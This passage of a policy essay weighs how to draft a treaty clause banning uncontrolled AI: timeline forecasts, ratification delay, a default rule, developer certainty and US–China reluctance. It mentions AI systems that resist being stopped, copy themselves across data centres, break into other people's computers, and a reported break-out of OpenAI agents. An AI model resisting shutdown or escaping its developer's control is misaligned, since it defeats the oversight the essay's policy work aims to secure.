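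How much delay would be safe in an AI treaty depends on which forecast is right. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates for a broader milestone, AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast was 2050, assuming the milestone is reached this century.

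If states adopted a treaty in 2027 and took the median 17 years to define the term, they would have a definition in 2044. That is well before the experts' date but far too late on the AI Futures forecast, under which even a four-year wait would be too long. The two groups were forecasting different things, so they disagree less than the dates suggest. Drafters cannot settle which forecast is right, but waiting too long is the worse mistake. Governments can revise a definition they wrote too early, but revision will not help much if a system escapes control while they are still drafting.

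Ratification would add to the delay. The Council of Europe's AI convention had one ratification two years after it opened for signature. If the illustrative treaty were signed in 2027 and took two years to enter into force, its definition or its default would not apply until 2030. Before then, only paragraph 2 would be in operation, because signatories apply it from the day they sign.

### Would it bind anyone?

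Paragraph 1 alone would bind almost nobody, because it leaves the banned conduct undefined. It would be as weak as Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe convention, under which a government that considers no AI use incompatible with human rights has nothing to assess. Paragraph 2 remedies this by listing agreed cases. This lets the clause begin with cases that need no definition, whereas the founders of the International Criminal Court suspended its power over aggression until they had one.

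The list covers only conduct that companies already want to avoid, and OpenAI would have tried to stop its agents even without a treaty, so the ban adds little at first. The notice to other governments adds more, because an agent loose on the internet can cross borders long before a company finishes its own investigation.

### Stalling the deciding body

Governments that dislike a definition can delay it for years wherever they have a veto. Last month Russia's objections reduced the autonomous weapons group's mandate to one that does not mention negotiating. Under the clause, stalling leads to a default that would be very inconvenient for several advanced developers, so the states that host them have a reason to finish the definition on time.

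A strict default creates the opposite danger, that governments that like it could block every definition to keep it. The separate majorities give states without advanced developers the votes to do this. The default in paragraph 4 is therefore deliberately incomplete. It covers systems that resist being stopped, but not a system that copies itself around its own developer's data centres without permission. Campaigners also want to prohibit that, and could do so only through a definition.

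It is hard to know how strict to make the default. If it is too mild, nobody will mind missing the deadline, but if it is too harsh, the United States and China will not sign, and the clause will bind only countries with little to lose. Negotiators could test a few versions in private before putting one in the text.

### Certainty for developers

Developers will complain that they cannot obey a rule with an undefined term. A company that has spent heavily on training a model would reasonably want to know whether it may sell it. A limit on computation is better in this respect, because an engineer can check compliance before training starts.

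To reduce the uncertainty, the clause could let a developer describe a planned system to the Panel and get an answer within, say, 60 days. A government that followed the answer would be safe from complaint. The clause should also bar governments from prosecuting individuals under the phrase until it has a definition, as with the crime of aggression. Some uncertainty would remain, but developers already face a lot of it without a treaty. After the July break-out, OpenAI had to deal with 15 attorneys general, each with their own state's laws.

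A numerical threshold also provides less certainty if an international body can change it. Under MIRI's draft, a company planning next year's training run would need to guess where the technical body might move the threshold.

### False comfort

Vague words can persuade people that governments have dealt with a danger when they have only named it. The recent US–China record supports this worry. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* finds that the two governments define "strategic stability" differently. The American fact sheet from May's summit also raised concerns about rare earths, which the main Chinese account did not name. Bessent listed the understanding on military AI among the major achievements of Trump's Asian trip, although nobody has produced a text of it.

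A treaty would not automatically do better. One protection is to have each government publish, when it signs, how it would judge a dozen described cases, including the two above. Journalists and parliaments could then see where the signatories disagreed. Diplomats would resist, because ambiguity is often useful to them only while nobody looks at it closely. If they refused to publish anything, that would suggest they had agreed on little.

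The risk of false comfort is also a reason to give the agreement a modest name. A "ban on uncontrolled AI" that at first covered only break-ins to other people's computers would mislead the public, even if lawyers understood its limited scope.

### Unwillingness

The most damaging objection is that drafting is irrelevant because the governments that matter do not want a ban. MacCarthy and Schonander come close to recommending that they shouldn't want one yet. They say the US–China talks should be limited to exchanging technical methods for problems such as cyberattacks and help with weapons, and should not seek a binding treaty or shared norms. Red lines might follow once the two sides have slowly built trust. They disagree with the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks the two governments could define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation as part of a crisis-management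 system.

Much of the evidence favours the pessimists. Trump rejected global regulation on the same day as the talks in Shenzhen. The autonomous weapons talks stalled after the delegations had agreed on what they were discussing. A treaty clause cannot make a government want a rule, and a reluctant government can decline to sign.

But the slow process that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend has the same weakness as an undefined term with no deadline, since nobody has to say when there is enough trust. Their account of the 2024 nuclear statement also suggests a smaller step, in which each government declares a restraint that it would observe anyway. The United States and China have already promised a channel for AI incidents but have not said what counts as an incident. They could adopt the first sentence of paragraph 2 as a starting definition, at the G20 meeting in Miami or later, without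 a treaty or a ban. They would only have to tell each other when an AI system has broken into somebody else's computers without anyone's permission. If they refused that, they would also refuse a prohibition, however well drafted.
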